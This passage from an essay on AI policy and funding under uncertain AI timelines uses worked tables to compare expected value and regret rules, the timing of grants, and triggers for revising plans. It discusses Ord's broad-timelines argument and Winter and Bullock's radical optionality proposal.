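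Whether the real chance is above 69% now depends partly on what counts as a critical system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than this or fails when AI takes longer. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. He points out that METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is evidence about automating AI research, but doesn't show that the resulting AI will soon surpass experts in fields where data is harder to collect.

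A funder could accept both arguments and estimate a 75% chance of AI that automates AI research within two years, but only a 40% chance of AI that surpasses experts at everything. The 75% estimate is the relevant one for emergency security, because a model that can automate AI research is already worth stealing.

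## Dividing a budget and deciding when to revise it

The obvious way to turn scores and rough probabilities into grants is to fund the intervention with the highest expected value. In the worked table of five interventions, with all four scenarios equally likely, that is ready-to-use safety measures, which average 5.75. A more cautious funder might instead choose the intervention whose largest regret is smallest, which is government evaluation capacity.

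### Expected value or smallest regret

| Intervention | Mean score | Regret, gradual-closed | Gradual-open | Fast-closed | Fast-open | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Government evaluation capacity | 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B. Broad legislation | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| C. Misuse filters on hosted models | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| D. Hardening infrastructure | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
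| E. Ready-to-use safety measures | 5.75 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. He has in mind people who imagine spending years on a project that AI then makes pointless. They would feel foolish, but the project could still have been the best choice given what they knew at the time.

The formal rule is also flawed because it ignores how likely each scenario is. Suppose the gradual-closed scenario had only a 1% chance and the other three had 33% each. Ready-to-use measures would average 6.63 and evaluation capacity 5.34, but the rule would still select evaluation capacity. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. If someone proposed an intervention worth 13 in the fast-closed scenario and nothing elsewhere, the largest regret for evaluation capacity would rise from 5 to 8.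 The rule would then select ready-to-use measures, whose largest regret would be 6, even though neither intervention had changed.

The rule makes more sense when nobody trusts the probabilities. Ready-to-use measures have a higher mean than evaluation capacity only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 45%. A funder who is unsure whether the chance is 40% or 60% can average the two and choose ready-to-use measures. But suppose half of a grant panel puts the chance at 10%, the other half puts it at 90%, and neither half will change its estimate. Ready-to-use measures are worth 3.95 to the first group and 7.55 to the second, while legislation is worth 7.3 and 1.7. Evaluation capacity is worth 5.9 and 5.1, so both groups could accept it.

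### Why spread the money at all

Suppose the funder has two units of money, and the first unit spent on an intervention buys the score shown for it in the table. A second unit spent on the same intervention is worth half as much, perhaps because the best people already work on it.

| Purchase | Gradual-closed | Gradual-open | Fast-closed | Fast-open | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-to-use measures twice | 4.5 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 8.625 |
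| Ready-to-use measures and evaluation capacity | 9 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 11.25 |

The mixed budget does at least as well in every scenario, so even a funder who doesn't mind risk should prefer it. If the second unit kept its full value, buying two units of ready-to-use measures would score higher, 11.5 to 11.25. But the mixed budget scores higher if the second unit loses more than about 4% of its value.

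A small donor has less reason to split money between interventions, because a small gift barely changes the value of the next one. The donor should give everything to the intervention with the highest value, given what others have already funded. For example, if someone else has bought the first unit of ready-to-use measures, the next unit is worth 2.875, less than the first unit of any other intervention in the table.

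### Spending some now and some later

The funder can also spend one unit now and keep the other until it knows more. Suppose it funds evaluation capacity now and then learns how fast takeoff will be. It then funds legislation if takeoff is gradual or ready-to-use measures if takeoff is fast, each of which averages 8 in the scenarios where it is chosen. The expected total is 5.5 + 8, or 13.5, compared with 11.25 for spending everything now.

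Delay usually reduces what the second unit can achieve. If it removes a fraction d of that unit's value, waiting is better when:

5.5 + 8 × (1 − d) > 11.25

This is true if d is below about 28%. The funder therefore needs to estimate how long the answer will take and how much of the second grant's value will be lost by then.

Evaluation capacity is the right thing to buy first, even though ready-to-use measures have a higher mean. If the funder bought ready-to-use measures first and takeoff turned out to be fast, it would already have the best intervention and would have to spend the second unit on something weaker. That plan yields 12.25 before any loss from delay. Funding evaluation capacity now and holding back the second unit yields 13.5, the same as holding back both, because evaluation capacity belongs in the best pair at either speed. Waiting to fund it therefore has no benefit and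 could reduce its value. Evaluators could also help determine how fast takeoff will be by measuring how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies.

The total of 13.5 applies only if the funder learns the true speed. If the study is right only 70% of the time, the total is 11.775, and waiting is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the second unit's value by less than about 8%.

The funder also needs the answer before the takeoff begins. In these scenarios AI can do all AI research two years from now, and companies must prepare ready-to-use measures before then. A funder who recognised a fast takeoff only after it began would have to fund something quicker, such as misuse filters, which average 5 in the fast scenarios. The plan would then yield at most 12. If the late start also reduced the law's value by a fifth, the plan would do worse than spending everything now.

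### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought recommends broad timelines, meaning a probability distribution that covers many years, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that many of them are wrong, although an equally informed opponent has the better view about half the time. Forecasters known for their certainty are also less certain than people think. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo gave AI that matches top experts at nearly everything a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. His group now expects it sooner, so those numbers are out of date. But anyone who had planned only for the most likely term would have ignored 65% of the distribution.

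Ord warns politicians not to respond to uncertainty about when AGI will arrive by believing whichever date is convenient because some expert finds it plausible. He also warns them not to wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until the events are already happening. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview, he compares a minister to the leaders of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or might take more than ten. The town should start on both an evacuation plan, which helps if the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava, which help if it comes late.

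Ord recommends hedging against the early arrival of advanced AI by putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments and universities do far too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may do too much, and may have moved from hedging to planning only for an early date, but he isn't sure because nobody can see everything the community is working on.

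#### Work that pays off late

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of its value. Slow projects can also grow large. For example, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had more than 10,000 members seventeen years after Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched it in 2009. If a slow project would achieve ten times as much as a quicker one, it is still worth eight times as much after a 20% deduction.

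If p is the chance that AI arrives before the slow project produces results, the slow project has to be more than 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as valuable as the quick one to be the better choice. With Ord's 20%, that threshold is 1.25 times. In the AI Futures Project's newer *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland and colleagues moved to a 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If AI that capable would make the project pointless, the threshold rises to between 1.5 and 2.9 times. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

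One objection to his examples is that he chose projects that succeeded, whereas most new organisations never reach 10,000 members. If a project has a 10% chance of achieving ten times as much as the alternative and otherwise achieves nothing, the two have the same expected value. Any chance that AI arrives before the project succeeds lowers the project's expected value.

The formula also assumes that the quick project does the same amount of good whenever AI arrives. Suppose it does three times as much good if AI arrives early, because fewer people are working on the problem then. Its expected value becomes 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4, and the slow project has to be 1.75 times as valuable instead of 1.25. Ord accepts that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

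Long-term plans also have to suit a world different from today's. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before his essay, and that the leading companies may be different by 2035. He would therefore spend less time on AI news and be less willing to compromise on principles to please today's corporate and government leaders.

#### One person and a community

Suppose a hundred researchers all think short timelines have a 60% chance and long timelines have a 40% chance. If each of them prepares for the more likely case, nobody prepares for long timelines. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, and the two cases are equally important, the best division matches the probabilities, with 60 researchers preparing for short timelines and 40 for long ones.

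Individuals don't have to split their own time 60 to 40. An engineer who can improve monitoring at a leading company this year should do that, and a civil servant who could run a ministry in ten years should probably stay in government. Funders and career advisers are better placed to check the overall balance, because they see many people's plans. Ord objects to advice telling everybody to work only on projects that produce results within a year, since the people giving it rarely know what everybody else could be doing.

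### Radical optionality

In their April 2026 essay for LawAI, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock recommend that governments build up their ability to regulate AI now and hold back heavy rules until the need for them is clear. This resembles buying evaluation capacity first and keeping the second unit of the budget in reserve. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what risks and benefits it will bring, that a technology with its military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

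They reject leaving everything to the market, because hardly anyone would apply that principle to private ownership of nuclear weapons. They also reject strict rules written in advance, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home music taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete.

Their list of measures is mostly about information and people:

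- Companies would report to the government on their most capable models and publish their safety policies, and auditors would later check both. Winter and Bullock estimate that an earlier American reporting proposal would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.
- Employees who report serious dangers would have legal protection even if the company had broken no law.
- Governments would test models themselves, set voluntary security standards, and pay more for technical staff. A reserve of private experts could help in an emergency.
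- Congress would not override state AI laws before it had decided on a federal approach.

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on such measures. They think a measure with only a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history is worth many times its cost. As the critics in RAND's report point out, this kind of argument can justify nearly any spending. It also doesn't help a government choose between two measures that it justifies. In the worked table, a second unit of evaluation capacity adds only 2.75 points, less than the first unit of anything else.

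#### How long a government can hold back

Waiting to regulate is harmless only while there is still enough time to legislate. In the worked scenarios, broad legislation takes five years and a gradual takeoff ends seven years from now, so a parliament that wants the law in force by then can wait at most two years. In the fast scenarios, it is already too late to put most of the law in force. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a government may need to regulate substantively if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Someone who thinks this is already happening can accept their whole list and still reject the instruction to hold back.

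They propose strong oversight by elected politicians to address the libertarian worry about over-regulation. They worry more that a government will use its new powers to entrench itself or punish opponents, so they left broader emergency powers off their list, although such powers would be useful if a company lost control of a system. They cite a dispute in which they believe the American government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

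That choice is defensible, but it weakens the strategy in a fast takeoff. A government's evaluators could recognise within days that a training run is dangerous, and the government could have no legal way to stop it. Anyone who scores evaluation capacity at 5 in the fast scenarios should check which existing powers would let ministers act on the evaluators' findings.

### Testing a plan against many futures

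All these calculations need at least rough probabilities. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), starts with the plan and leaves the probabilities until later. It suits what planners call deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. An analyst builds a simple model, runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and looks for what the failures have in common. The analyst then changes the plan to deal with those failures and tests it again.

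A small version can be worked out by hand. Suppose AI can do all AI research after 1 to 10 years, and the takeoff then lasts 0 to 5 years, counting only whole years. That makes 60 possible futures. A law fails if it comes into force after the takeoff ends.

| Plan | Futures in which it fails |
|---|---|
| A law that takes five years | 10 of 60 |
| The same law, delayed by two years | 21 of 60 |
| A short emergency law that takes two years | 1 of 60 |

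The five-year law fails whenever the takeoff ends within four years, whether because AI arrives early or because it then improves fast. A two-year delay in parliament more than doubles the number of failures, so a planner should watch the bill's progress as closely as AI's. Passing a short emergency law first covers nearly all the gaps, if a short law is strong enough to help.

The analyst uses probabilities only at the end, so ten failures in 60 don't mean a one-in-six chance of failure. At that point, the analyst asks how likely the bad futures would have to be before another plan became better. The 45% threshold between ready-to-use measures and evaluation capacity is one such probability. People who disagree about the exact chance may still agree on whether it is above or below the threshold.

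#### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, adds a map of what to do next. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure will stop being good enough, which measures could replace it, and what to monitor so that they can switch in time. They also try to avoid early steps that close off later ones. Winter and Bullock object on similar grounds to a proposed US ban that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without putting any federal rules in place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a bill in 2025.

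The warning has to come early enough to leave time to build the replacement. Suppose a safeguard stops working once AI can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, and a better safeguard takes a year to build. The length will double three times during that year, so work has to start when AI can do 20-hour tasks. If progress speeds up and the length doubles every two months, work has to start at 2.5 hours. A trigger still set at 20 hours would leave only six months to build the replacement.

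#### What exists for AI

Planners have mostly used these methods for problems such as water, climate and energy. Mengesha, for instance, cites work by Mangin, Bluck and colleagues (2025) on British state support for nuclear power. New research on environmental planning still cites both founding works. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) is one example.

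AI policy has borrowed the method's ideas more than its simulations. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) draws on climate policy, financial regulation and public health. It recommends that regulators have the resources to act early and scale up, that their rules respond quickly to changing conditions, and that they set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. CFG's test of policy options against five scenarios is closer to the full method, but five scenarios show less clearly than a thousand simulation runs where a plan starts to fail.

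More runs won't help if the model behind them is wrong. Engineers have long records of river levels, but nobody has a tested model of how governments and companies behave during a takeoff. If the model wrongly assumes that companies report dangerous capabilities honestly, every run will contain the same mistake.

### What a trigger should do

Sarma and colleagues recommend naming in advance the events that should make a government reconsider its plans. Their two examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either one would mean revising plans that assume long timelines.

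Sarma and colleagues warn against letting AI milestones trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations, mastered tests that researchers had designed to last for years, and gained users very quickly, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people dispute what crossing them means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments.

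This history is weaker evidence against commitments than it looks, because governments had not generally committed to any response to an exam result or a test score. It mainly shows that a milestone has little effect if nobody has decided how to respond to it. Winter and Bullock favour regulation that includes "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. The leading AI companies' safety policies work similarly.

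Choosing the condition is difficult, though. California's vetoed bill SB-1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this limit would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because amending the law would take many months. A company that knows the threshold can also try to stay just below it.

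A sensible compromise is to make the minor, reversible steps automatic. If evaluators find that AI has automated half of a company's research, the finding could trigger a meeting of ministers within a week, more access for evaluators and the release of money already set aside. Ministers would still decide whether to halt training. This prevents people from ignoring the event but doesn't force them to follow an outdated plan.

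### Matching signals to decisions

Sarma and colleagues match different policies to different kinds of evidence.

| Policy | What should prompt a change |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | Dangerous capabilities that appear in tests, even before release |
| Research, infrastructure and training | No single signal, since the work should continue steadily |
| Help for workers | Observed job losses, wages and productivity |

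A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so a government that waits until it goes on sale will act too late. Evaluators therefore need access to unreleased models. They also have to judge whether the capability would make a practical difference to an attacker, who can still face obstacles outside the laboratory even if the model scores highly on tests. Sarma and colleagues advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being unprepared would be much worse than building evaluation capacity too early.

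A plan to help workers after job losses appear works only if the losses build up over years. Sarma and colleagues warn that the losses could come too suddenly for such a plan if AI automated a broad range of office work at once.

Sarma and colleagues would judge how fast takeoff will be by tracking the share of AI research that AI systems do. AI companies can measure this best, but each may hesitate to publish figures that could help its rivals or attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that companies agree on common measurements, perhaps with government help. They also want reviews more often than once a year. If a trigger is equally likely to occur at any time, the average delay before the next review is six months with annual reviews and six weeks with quarterly ones. A takeoff that lasts a few months could begin and end between two annual reviews.

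A funder should also work out in advance which changes in the forecast would alter its budget. If it has two units to spend and will learn nothing more, one should go to evaluation capacity whatever the chance of a fast takeoff. The other should go to ready-to-use measures if that chance is above about 39%, and to legislation if it is below. If changing a grant loses one point of value, a funder that has backed ready-to-use measures should switch to legislation only when the chance falls below about 30%, and switch back only when it rises above about 48%. A fall from 50% to 35% would therefore not justify a switch, but a fall to 25% would.
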